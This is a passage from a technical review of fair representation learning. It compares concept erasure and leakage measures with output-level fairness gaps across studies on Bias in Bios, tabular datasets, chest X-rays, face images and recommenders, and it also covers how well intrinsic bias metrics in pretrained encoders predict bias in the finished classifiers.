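The researchers tested whether this could happen with real vectors by applying RLACE, a linear erasure method that trains a projection against a linear attacker, to BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios. Afterwards, linear attackers were at most 2 percent more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. For 15 random pairs of occupations, the predictions of ordinary classifiers revealed little about gender. But with four to eight classes, they could construct linear heads whose predictions revealed gender almost perfectly.

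The heads in that experiment were trained to expose gender, and their classes did not correspond to real occupations. The experiment therefore shows that a multiclass head can use the gender information that remains after linear erasure, but not that a head trained to predict occupations would use it.

### Treating similar people differently

Petersen and colleagues add an objection that applies even when base rates are equal. One diagnosis can cover mild and severe illness, and the mix may differ between groups. Making the groups' vectors match can then force an encoder to represent patients with the same condition differently.

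Suppose 80 of 100 ill women have a mild form of a disease and 20 have a severe form, while 20 of 100 ill men have the mild form and 80 have the severe form. An encoder has one vector for "mild" and another for "severe", and conditional removal requires each vector to go to equal numbers of women and men. If the encoder assigns each vector to 50 women and 50 men, at least 30 mildly ill women must get the "severe" vector and at least 30 severely ill men must get the "mild" one. A doctor who used a score based on these vectors to decide whom to treat first would then treat some mildly ill women before severely ill men.

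Equalized odds for a yes-or-no diagnosis does not require removing S. A classifier that detects all 200 patients meets the true-positive condition while keeping the two vectors accurate. Removing S is therefore sufficient for parity in the decisions, and removing it within each label is sufficient for equalized odds, but neither is necessary.

Encoding group membership can have advantages. Petersen and colleagues suggest that an encoder might learn the aspects of sex or ethnicity that matter for a diagnosis, on a continuous scale. That could serve nonbinary and mixed-race patients better than a correction based on fixed categories. They describe this as an idealised possibility, and it needs testing.

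### No gain when the data stay the same

In much of medicine, accuracy for each group matters more than parity. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) proves that full removal cannot improve this accuracy if the training and test data come from the same distribution. An idealised encoder keeps features related to S only if they help to predict Y in training. When the distribution is the same, those features also help in testing, so removing them discards useful information.

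The second half of that argument assumes an unusual encoder that keeps little more information than its head uses. BERT and the X-ray encoders keep a great deal that their heads barely use, so removal may erase some of it without harming the task. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because removing information cannot improve the best possible prediction, although it can help an imperfect training process.

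The experimental results are consistent with this. Jones and colleagues trained 660 convolutional networks, not transformers, on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. When the data were split randomly into training and test sets, adversarial removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. Accuracy fell most where the attribute was hardest to recognise in the images. They suggest that the features of the group and the disease are more entangled in those cases.

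### A test on seven tasks

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, published in September 2026 by a group including Petersen, tests the theory directly on five tabular datasets and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The two CheXpert tasks are detecting fluid in the lungs (edema) and detecting an enlarged heart. The researchers compared ordinary training with full and conditional removal in 1,800 tabular runs and 60 X-ray runs, then trained several kinds of new attackers on the finished vectors.

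They also varied the difference in base rates. In the condition below, they deleted half the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate (women, in the X-rays). The figures are averages over three training runs with the strongest removal setting they tried.

| Task | Parity gap: ordinary | Full removal | Conditional removal | Equalized-odds gap: ordinary | Full removal | Conditional removal |
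|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

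Full removal reduced every parity gap to 0.05 or less, as expected from the theory. Its drawbacks were clearest on the Dutch census data. The best attacker's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.52, close to guessing, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the classifier's own AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Deleting examples does not fully explain the larger equalized-odds gap, which was still 0.27 after full removal at the natural base rates.

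Full removal can also make S easier to recover among people with the same label. In the Dutch data, an attacker's AUROC within each label rose from 0.77 to 0.79, even though overall leakage almost disappeared. The within-label AUROC rose by 0.07 in both the crime and Taiwan data. He et al. found substantial conditional leakage after LEACE, and these results show that a nonlinear method with almost no overall leakage can have the same problem.

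But trying to remove all group information narrowed the equalized-odds gap on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. The paper's title and conclusions leave out these improvements. On the X-rays, the gap roughly halved and the classifier's AUROC fell by only 0.01. Removal was incomplete there, since attackers could still predict the group with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. The researchers suspect that earlier studies reported benefits because their methods reduced unnecessary group information without removing all of it. The X-ray results fit that explanation, but those classifiers also had fairly small gaps to begin with.

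Conditional removal did better on equalized odds in six of the seven tasks. The exception was Communities and Crime, where one combination of group and label had fewer than 80 rows. Conditional removal never lowered AUROC by more than 0.03. Much of the parity gap usually remained, as the theory predicts.

The study supports the claim that full removal can create new unfairness where base rates differ widely. Its image-classifier results, the part closest to a transformer pipeline, give much weaker reason to avoid partial removal. The equalized-odds gaps also depend on the decision threshold, and the study used simulated differences in base rates.

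### When removal is justified

The strongest reason for full removal is label bias. Suppose 60 percent of each of two groups commit an offence, and the police catch every offender in one group but only half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 0.6 and 0.3. A classifier that identified every offender correctly would satisfy demographic parity, but it would appear wrong about 30 percent of the second group when compared with the records. The 0.3 in Zhao and Gordon's bound would then measure errors in the records rather than accuracy lost by enforcing parity.

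However, removing the protected attribute S does not reveal which training labels are wrong. When Jones and colleagues altered one group's training labels and tested on the original labels, adversarial removal gave little benefit over ordinary training.

Removal is more likely to help when the training data contain a **spurious correlation**, an association that will not hold in use. In the skewed version of Moji, for example, dialect predicts mood in the training tweets but not in the test tweets. Jones and colleagues created a similar problem by altering the images of one group during training and testing on unaltered images. Removal then improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group, but only where the group was easy to recognise in the images. Removal helped little when they instead dropped examples to create a spurious difference in base rates.

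**Moving to a new site** can also justify removing an attribute, in this case the hospital. A hospital may want an encoder that also works at a second hospital, from which it has only unlabelled scans. Petersen and colleagues describe this as the main use of invariant representations, because without labels from the second hospital, nobody can train directly on its patients or match the groups within each diagnosis. If the disease is more common at one hospital, removing every difference between them raises the same conflict as before.

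**Conditional removal** is more robust to changes in base rates. A representation that matches the groups within each label will keep doing so as long as the ill and healthy patients in each group resemble those in the training data. The 2026 study confirmed this by training models on data with equal base rates and testing them on data with increasingly unequal ones. The equalized-odds gap after conditional removal stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap after full removal grew from 0.02 to 0.19.

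Conditional removal needs true labels during training, inherits any bias in them, and can obscure differences in severity. If equal error rates are the only aim, group-specific thresholds can achieve them without changing H, provided the operator is allowed to use each person's group when making decisions.

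## What happens when both levels are measured on the same classifier?

When researchers measure leakage and output-level fairness on the same classifier, they often find that one improves a lot while the other barely changes. The two agree more often when the leakage test matches the fairness criterion. Some reported disagreements and successes occur because the attacker misses much of the leakage.

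### Eight classifiers on two datasets

Shen and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2022, training a plain classifier and seven debiased ones on the Moji tweets and on Bias in Bios, with five runs of each. They chose each method's settings by DTO, which combines accuracy and fairness but ignores leakage. They then trained an attacker, a small neural network, to predict dialect or gender from the last hidden layer. In the table, fairness is 100 minus GAP, the root mean square difference in true positive rates, and leakage is the attacker's accuracy in percent.

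| Method | Moji: fairness | Moji: leakage | Bios: fairness | Bios: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 61.2 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 85.6 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training | 90.4 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Gate | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| FairBatch | 90.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Penalty on unequal group losses | 90.1 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
| Contrastive loss, global | 88.1 | 54.2 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
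| Contrastive loss, within class | 84.1 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

On Moji, FairBatch has the highest fairness score, but its representations leak as much about the protected attribute as the plain classifier's. Gate, which feeds that attribute into the representation, is almost as fair and leaks it completely. The global contrastive loss brings the attacker's accuracy close to chance, but its predictions score about 2 points lower on fairness than those of FairBatch and Gate.

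Of the two experiments, only the one on Bias in Bios used a transformer. The global contrastive loss again gave the least leakage, but its fairness score was 0.8 points lower than with no debiasing. That difference is no larger than the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that a large fall in leakage brought no gain in fairness. Adversarial training had the highest fairness score on Bias in Bios and 9 points less leakage than the plain classifier.

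The weak result for the contrastive losses may have more to do with the number of occupations than with leakage. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two, four, six and eight occupations. The global contrastive loss had one of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness when the only occupations were nurse and surgeon, but the contrastive losses had the worst combinations when there were eight.

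The leakage figures for Bias in Bios also need a higher baseline than chance. Shen and colleagues list how many women and men each occupation has in the training data. By those counts, always guessing the more common gender in a person's true occupation would be right 62.7 percent of the time. A vector that recorded only occupation would therefore show leakage of about 62.7 percent. Leakage with the global contrastive loss is 76.3 percent, about 14 points higher.

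On Moji, the attacker probably missed some of the dialect information in the vector. The classifier trained with the global contrastive loss has a GAP of 11.9 points, and the test tweets are balanced by mood and dialect. If the classifier still predicts "happy" too often for African-American English, by a similar amount for happy and sad tweets, its demographic-parity gap is also about 12 points. Anyone could then guess the dialect from the predictions alone with 56 percent accuracy, better than the 54.2 percent the attacker achieved with the whole vector. Shen and colleagues describe their leakage scores as lower bounds. They tried nine attacker designs and found similar results for all the nonlinear ones, but they tested these designs only on the plain classifier, not on those trained to hide the attribute.

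### How much the correlations prove

Shen and colleagues found that the correlation between the two kinds of fairness was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bias in Bios. They concluded that there was no meaningful relationship.

To calculate the correlation, the paper puts the eight classifiers into five groups: the plain classifier, the two older methods that remove information (INLP and adversarial training), the two that target predictions (FairBatch and the loss penalty), Gate, and the two contrastive losses. It fits a normal distribution to each method's five runs and draws 20,000 artificial results from each group. The resulting 100,000 data points come from only eight methods, so the correlation is much less certain than the sample size suggests.

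It also depends heavily on which methods are in the set. The averages in the table above, with each of the five groups given equal weight, produce these correlations:

| Methods included | Moji | Bias in Bios |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.06 | −0.50 |
| Without Gate | 0.34 | −0.36 |
| Without the contrastive losses | −0.15 | 0.21 |

Gate leaks by design, so including it lowers the correlation on both datasets. Leaving out the contrastive losses reverses its sign on both. Another selection of methods could easily have produced a moderate positive or negative correlation. The published figure for Bias in Bios is weaker than the −0.50 here, and the variation between runs looks too small to explain the difference.

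Low leakage also does not guarantee the fairness criterion used in the correlation. Independence between H and S ensures demographic parity, but Shen and colleagues measured equal opportunity. Even for demographic parity, the Bias in Bios classifiers all had leakage of 76 percent or more, where the 2B − 1 bound permits a gap of over 50 points and so constrains their predictions very little.

The individual cases are better evidence than the correlation. Gate and FairBatch show that predictions can be fair without low leakage, and the global contrastive loss lowered leakage by 22 points without making predictions fairer. Leteno and colleagues also found, within one method on the same dataset, that a stronger penalty lowered leakage but made predictions slightly less equal.

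### Leakage among people with the same label

Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare people who have the same true label, so their natural counterpart is an attacker tested among people with the same label. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* reports both kinds of leakage for the seven tasks on which it compared ordinary training with full and conditional removal. The table gives the best attacker's AUROC among people with the same label, followed by the equalized-odds gap.

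| Task | Ordinary training | Full removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.99 / 0.28 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.56 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.28 | 0.57 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.62 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.53 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.65 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.11 | 0.54 / 0.04 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.98 / 0.10 | 0.63 / 0.05 | 0.59 / 0.02 |
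| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.98 / 0.09 | 0.65 / 0.05 | 0.62 / 0.01 |

Ranking the three classifiers by this leakage gives the same order as ranking them by equalized-odds gap in five of the seven tasks. The exceptions are Adult and Communities and Crime. Overall leakage, which ignores the label, matches the equalized-odds order only for the two X-ray tasks. On the Dutch data, overall leakage is lowest for the classifier with by far the largest equalized-odds gap.

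Part of the disagreement that Shen and colleagues found may therefore come from pairing overall leakage with a criterion that depends on the label. They did not measure leakage within each occupation, so this remains a conjecture for BERT. The pattern also holds only within a task. Leakage is higher on the Dutch data than on Communities and Crime (0.77 versus 0.66), but the gap is smaller (0.05 versus 0.20).

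A classifier can improve on all of these measures and still become less fair in another way. For edema, full removal narrowed both the parity gap and the equalized-odds gap. But women and men also came to differ more in how far their average predicted risk was from the true rate, with the difference growing from 0.01 to 0.10. A doctor who read the scores as probabilities would be misled more about one sex than the other.

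### Noise lowers leakage, and a penalty narrows the gap

Tang and colleagues designed FairNVT to improve fairness at both levels at once. It starts from a frozen vision transformer and adds two sets of small trainable layers, called adapters. The task adapter produces a vector for predicting, for example, whether a face is smiling, while the sensitive adapter produces one for predicting gender. An orthogonality loss pushes the two vectors to carry different information.

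The method then shortens the sensitive vector if it exceeds a maximum length, adds random noise to it, and joins it to the task vector. The head receives this fused vector. To promote demographic parity, training penalizes the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

Tang and colleagues trained versions with and without each part on CelebA photographs, with smiling as the label and gender as the protected attribute. Without the orthogonality loss, the results were:

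| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | Parity gap 14.1 points, attacker 98.9% | Parity gap 14.8 points, attacker 54.2% |
| With the penalty | Parity gap 8.6 points, attacker 98.9% | Parity gap 9.8 points, attacker 53.0% |

The penalty cut the parity gap by at least 5 points and did not affect the attacker. Noise cut the attacker's accuracy by about 45 points but did not narrow the gap. The four versions with the orthogonality loss showed the same pattern. The smallest gap, 8.6 points, came from a classifier whose vectors reveal gender almost perfectly.

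Each figure comes from one training run, so differences of a point or so mean little. But the pattern is too large to be chance, and it persists at other settings. When Tang and colleagues raised the noise level from 1 to 100, the attacker's accuracy fell from 67.4 to 50.5 percent, but the parity gap moved only from 9.4 to 9.2 points. When they raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 1, the parity gap fell from 14.5 to 5.7 points, while the attacker's accuracy stayed at about 53 percent. The strongest penalty also raised the equalized-odds gap from 4.8 to 6.1 points.

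Their main ablation gives noise a more favourable role. It adds the components one at a time and reports the most accurate version of each variant:

| | Smiling, by gender: accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Big nose, by age: accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 89.6 | 16.4 | 5.2 | 81.2 | 30.8 | 22.0 |
| Penalty alone | 91.4 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 80.7 | 22.2 | 9.9 |
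| Full method | 93.1 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 83.4 | 22.9 | 11.1 |

For smiling, the penalty alone narrows the parity gap by 5.3 points, compared with 7.3 for the full method. For recognising a big nose, with age as the protected attribute, the penalty alone gives smaller gaps but lower accuracy than the full method. The other components therefore seem to help mainly with accuracy.

Selecting the most accurate run also makes the variants hard to compare. A version with both adapters and the penalty, but no noise or orthogonality loss, has a parity gap of 14.4 points in this ablation. What appears to be the same design has a gap of 8.6 points in the single-run comparison, so the settings matter as much as the components.

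### An attacker that overlooks half the vector

The leakage figures for FairNVT look better than they should. For the smiling task, Tang and colleagues trained separate attackers on the different vectors, with these accuracies:

| Vector | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensitive vector, without noise | 99.0% |
| Sensitive vector, with noise | 51.7% |
| Task vector | 68.3% |
| Fused vector | 52.1% |
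| Fused vector, 50 noise draws averaged | 92.5% |

The fused vector contains the whole task vector. An attacker could ignore the noisy half, so the best attack on the fused vector must be at least as accurate as the best attack on the task vector. Accuracy was 68.3 percent on the task vector but only 52.1 percent on the fused vector, which means that the attacker on the fused vector failed to learn. Larger networks with three and ten hidden layers scored about the same, at 52.2 and 52.4 percent.

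The size of the noise explains the failure. At the settings that match the main results, the sensitive vector has a length of at most 10, and each of its 768 numbers receives noise with a standard deviation of 50, so the added noise typically has a length of nearly 1,400. The attacker has to find a modest signal in the task half while the other half varies widely at random.

The noise does protect its own half of the vector. Suppose the method limits the sensitive vector to length C and adds noise with standard deviation Cσ to each number. Gender is easiest to recover if all the women's vectors sit at one point and all the men's at the opposite point, a distance of 2C apart. An attacker who averages k noisy copies reduces the noise by a factor of √k, so:

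highest possible balanced accuracy = Φ(√k / σ)

Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. With σ = 5, this ceiling applies to every attacker on the noisy half, however powerful:

| Noise draws averaged | Ceiling for the noisy half | Measured on the fused vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| 5 | 67.3% | 63.6% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 92.5% |

FairNVT draws new noise for every prediction. If a service returned the fused vector, a user could submit one photograph 50 times, average the vectors and recover gender almost as accurately as without noise. Drawing the noise once for each photograph and storing the result would prevent this attack.

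The task half has no comparable protection. Tang and colleagues ran one test with C reduced from 10 to 1 and σ unchanged. The noise then shrinks along with the sensitive vector, so the ceiling for that half remains 57.9 percent, but the attacker's accuracy on the fused vector rose to 89.0 percent. The noisy half can add only about 8 points to what the task vector reveals, so the task vector in that run must have revealed gender with roughly 80 percent accuracy. The smaller noise only made the gender information in the task vector easier to find.

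The fall from 98.9 to about 53 percent therefore greatly overstates how much the noise lowers leakage. This does not affect the result for the penalty, which produced equally fair predictions from a vector that leaked almost everything.

### Fair predictions without low leakage

FairSplit gives stronger evidence that changing a representation can make predictions fairer. Shkabrii and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer to predict whether a person in a photograph was at least 30, with gender as the protected attribute. Their method passes only the "Fair Space", here 552 of the encoder's 768 dimensions, to the classification head. The parity gap fell from 23.0 to 9.5 points, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 22.3 to 8.1. The classifier kept 97 percent of its average precision.

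A Fair Space trained with frozen encoders for recognising high cheekbones in CelebA also reduced the parity gap when a new head was fitted to predict age without using gender labels. The gap fell from 21.4 to 9.1 points with the transformer version of CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, and from 23.5 to 9.1 with DINOv2, another vision transformer.

A nonlinear attacker could nevertheless still recover the protected attribute from the Fair Space. The theorem that Shkabrii and colleagues prove for linear heads explains how both results can hold:

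largest gap between groups' average scores ≤ c · B · √(K · d) · √HSIC(H, S)

B is the largest weight in the head, K is the number of classes, d is the number of dimensions in the Fair Space, and c is a constant that grows as the smallest group shrinks. HSIC here uses linear kernels, so it is zero whenever the groups have the same average vector. A linear head's average scores must then also match across groups, even if the groups' vectors differ in other ways that a neural network can detect. The theorem covers average scores but not final decisions, which depend on a threshold.

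Leakage that a linear head can't use could still affect another head. Shkabrii and colleagues replaced the linear head with a multi-layer network on two face datasets and found that much of the improvement remained. The multi-layer head therefore did not necessarily use the leakage an attacker could find, probably because it was learning a different task from the attacker's.

Two classifiers can also reveal a protected attribute equally well and differ in fairness. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes image classifiers trained on data in which the label and the protected attribute were associated. The training sets contained between 25 and 2,500 examples that broke this association, and the set with 2,500 was balanced. A linear attacker recovered the attribute about equally well from the balanced classifier and the biased ones, but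 the balanced classifier was much more accurate for its worst-served group. The training data changed how the classifiers used the attribute but had little effect on how much of it they encoded.

Recommender systems show a similar separation, although they output a ranked list rather than a class. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) trained film recommenders on data from about 6,000 people and tested them on people not in that data. They trained attack models to predict gender and age from either the internal vector or the 40 recommended films. As the fairness objective became stronger, the attack on the recommendations approached an AUROC of 0.5, while the attack on the vectors still reached about 0.6. Models with equal leakage also differed in how much their recommendations varied by group.

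Vassøy and colleagues conclude that debiasing the vectors makes recommendations more similar across groups, but that leakage is a poor way to compare models. Their attack on the recommendations has the same weakness as the attack on FairNVT's fused vector. In artificial examples where a simple average would have reached about 0.6, the neural network they used for the attack often scored no higher than 0.5. The recommendations may therefore reveal somewhat more than the researchers measured.

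### Erasing demographics from chest X-ray vectors

Askari and Golnari provide the clearest case in which erasing information changed a medical classifier's error rates. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the vectors of two frozen encoders, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They then trained small neural networks as new heads to detect findings in CheXpert X-rays. They measured fairness by underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a finding whom the classifier labels as having none. They compared each group with the largest one, which for age was patients between 60 and 80.

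| Underdiagnosis gap | BiomedCLIP: before | After | RAD-DINO: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black patients, compared with white patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

For patients under 40, the gap on BiomedCLIP fell by about two thirds, and it shrank in all three training runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 0.073 to 0.153. The test AUROC fell by about 0.02. The racial gap on BiomedCLIP also shrank, but its confidence interval includes zero.

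Erasure left patients aged 80 and over worse off relative to those between 60 and 80. Before erasure, the BiomedCLIP classifier missed illness slightly less often in the older group, a gap of −0.027. Afterwards, it missed illness more often in that group, by 0.035. An audit of only the youngest patients would have found the improvement in their results but missed this change.

Leakage and unfairness did fall together for age. Erasure lowered a nonlinear attacker's AUROC for age from 0.820 to 0.561 on BiomedCLIP and from 0.853 to 0.692 on RAD-DINO. The gap for patients under 40 fell by 68 percent on BiomedCLIP and by 26 percent on RAD-DINO, so it shrank more on the encoder that lost more information about age. With only two encoders, this could be a coincidence.

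Sex showed the opposite pattern, with an underdiagnosis gap between women and men near zero throughout, even though sex was the easiest attribute to recover. On RAD-DINO, a nonlinear attacker still recovered it after erasure with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.998 before. This difference between age and sex fits Kim and colleagues' finding that linear heads on chest X-ray vectors relied much more on age than on sex.

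These gains are less certain than they look from the confidence intervals, which are based on only three runs. Askari and Golnari also fitted LEACE on all the patients, including the test patients. Underdiagnosis is only one kind of error, and a gap can narrow because the comparison group does worse. Before any erasure, the gaps in a second dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, were small and followed a different pattern, so the improvement for younger patients may not carry over to other hospitals.

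Erasure did not protect against membership inference, which identifies patients whose records were used in training. The attack's AUROC on RAD-DINO was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. Replacing the neural-network head with a linear one lowered the AUROC to 0.694 without reducing diagnostic performance.

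## Does bias in a pretrained encoder predict bias in the finished classifier?

Stereotyped associations in a pretrained encoder, known as intrinsic bias, are a poor predictor of how unfair a classifier built on that encoder will be. A better predictor is how easily a probe can extract gender from the encoder after it has been trained on the task, but that relationship is strong for some tasks and weak for others.

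### Association tests and masked-word scores

The most common measure of intrinsic bias is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each job word w, the test computes:

s(w) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

It then compares two sets of job words, X and Y:

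d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across both sets

Suppose "he" has the vector (1, 0) and "she" has (0, 1). X contains "surgeon" and "engineer", and Y contains "teacher" and "nurse".

| Word | Vector | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| engineer | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| teacher | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
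| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The averages are 0.44 and −0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so d = 0.88 / 0.50 = 1.76. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. But d doesn't measure the absolute size of the associations. If all four were ten times weaker, the standard deviation would also be ten times smaller, and d would still be 1.76.

WEAT uses one vector for each word, but in BERT the vector for "nurse" depends on the rest of the sentence. A version called SEAT therefore places the words in bland sentences, and another called CEAT samples many real sentences and averages the results.

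Masked-word scores use the encoder's own predictions instead. The researcher gives it a template such as "___ is a nurse" and records the probabilities of "she" and "he", then hides the occupation too and records them again:

score = log(P(she | nurse) / P(she)) − log(P(he | nurse) / P(he))

If "nurse" raises the probability of "she" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers that of "he" from 0.5 to 0.2, the score is log 2 − log 0.4, or about 1.6. A score of zero means that the occupation changes the probability of both pronouns by the same factor.

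### Changing the encoder first

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts unfair outputs. They used word2vec and fastText, older methods that give each word the same vector in every context, so their results don't directly concern transformers. They made the vectors more or less stereotyped, froze them, and trained systems to detect hate speech in English and Spanish. They also trained systems for coreference resolution in English, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to.

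"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" compared hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation between WEAT, a measure of bias in word embeddings, and gaps in precision or recall between groups. In coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. For recall in English hate speech detection, editing the finished vectors produced a positive correlation, while rebalancing their training text produced a negative one.

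Part of the problem was that WEAT and the tasks used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the task tests. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, got a more hopeful result with RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on group names such as "Muslim". They then discarded the classification head and fine-tuned the encoder again on new examples without the penalty. Its accuracy on non-hateful news sentences that mention such groups was 81.4 percent, compared with 75.4 percent when the first round had no penalty. Applying the penalty in the final round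 reduced bias more on most of their measures.

Jin and colleagues also report that the benefit carries over to other datasets and tasks, though less stably when they mitigate several biases in one encoder. Their study shows that an encoder can stay debiased through later training. They debiased the encoder on a labelled task and measured only outputs, so the study doesn't show whether an association score would have predicted the result.

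Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared intrinsic and output bias across a range of language models, both encoders and text generators. According to *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), Cao's team found little transfer after fine-tuning and attributed this to mismatched metrics and noisy datasets. For example, they measured stereotypes before fine-tuning by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences, and afterwards by running a stereotype classifier on different text.

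Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, asked how much of a classifier's bias comes from pretraining and how much from the task data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from the scrubbed version of Bias in Bios and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they added noise to the encoder's weights, replaced them with random ones, or used SentDebias, a method that subtracts a gender direction from the vectors.

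None of this changed the occupation classifier's gaps much. At every strength of SentDebias, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even a RoBERTa with no pretraining had almost the same pattern of gaps across occupations as the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93. Its accuracy was lower, at 80.4 percent compared with 86.3 percent.

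In the unmodified model, the masked-word score had a correlation of 0.43 with the output gaps. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to stereotypes that occur in both the pretraining text and the biographies. In their regression, lowering the masked-word score by 0.3, about the reduction SentDebias produced for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. A 10 percent increase in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a change of 6.5 percent.

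Pretraining mattered more for toxicity classification. When the researchers deleted every mention of identity terms such as "gay" from the training comments, the pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of false positives across those terms (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). Without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.09. RoBERTa had probably learned from web text that such words often appear in insults.

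In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues tested three ways of debiasing the encoders BERT-large and ALBERT-large before fine-tuning. On BERT-large, the intrinsic metrics gave conflicting results. A method that pushes job words away from gender words greatly improved the SEAT score but worsened the masked-word score, and SentDebias did the reverse.

The encoders were then fine-tuned on Bias in Bios and on a collection of online comments. None of the three methods by itself significantly reduced the gap in true positive rates. Removing or swapping gendered words in the task data worked better, and combining swapped task data with an encoder pretrained on swapped text worked best.

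SentDebias significantly improved one output measure, which was how much a prediction changed when the researchers swapped the gendered words in a biography. Unlike the other two methods, SentDebias removes gender information from the sentence vector that the classification head receives, which makes it closer to concept erasure than to correcting stereotypes about individual words.

Tokpo and colleagues also criticise the masked-word score that Steed and colleagues used. They argue that SentDebias lowers the score by changing the pronoun vectors, while the encoder's inner layers still associate occupations with gender. But SentDebias also gave the lowest bias when they reversed the test and predicted job words from pronouns. The criticism doesn't affect the results with random weights either, so Steed and colleagues' main conclusion still holds.

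### Debiasing the task, then measuring the encoder

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) reversed the usual order by fine-tuning RoBERTa on ordinary or debiased task data and then examining the resulting encoder with two metrics, CEAT and compression. Compression is the number of bits needed to list people's genders without the encoder's vectors, divided by the number needed with them. Higher compression means a probe can extract gender more easily.

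Some debiasing might affect only the classification head. To test this, the researchers froze each fine-tuned encoder and trained a new head on the original, biased data. The table shows the results for Bias in Bios as the average absolute gap in true positive rate across the 28 occupations. The paper reports the sum of these gaps.

| Training data | Compression | Mean gap, original head | Mean gap, new head |
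|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered words removed | 1.70 | 7.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Genders balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Genders balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 7.7 | 9.3 |

Dropping examples produced the fairest classifier, but much of the improvement disappeared with the new head. Repeating examples made gender easier to extract from the encoder, which became the least fair of the four with a new head. Ranking the encoders by compression gives the same order as ranking them by their gaps with the new head, but not with the original head.

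They also used R² to measure how well each metric predicts the summed gap across individual training runs. R² is the share of the variation in the gap that a straight line based on the metric accounts for.

| Metric | Occupation, original head | Occupation, new head | Coreference, original head | Coreference, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| CEAT | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

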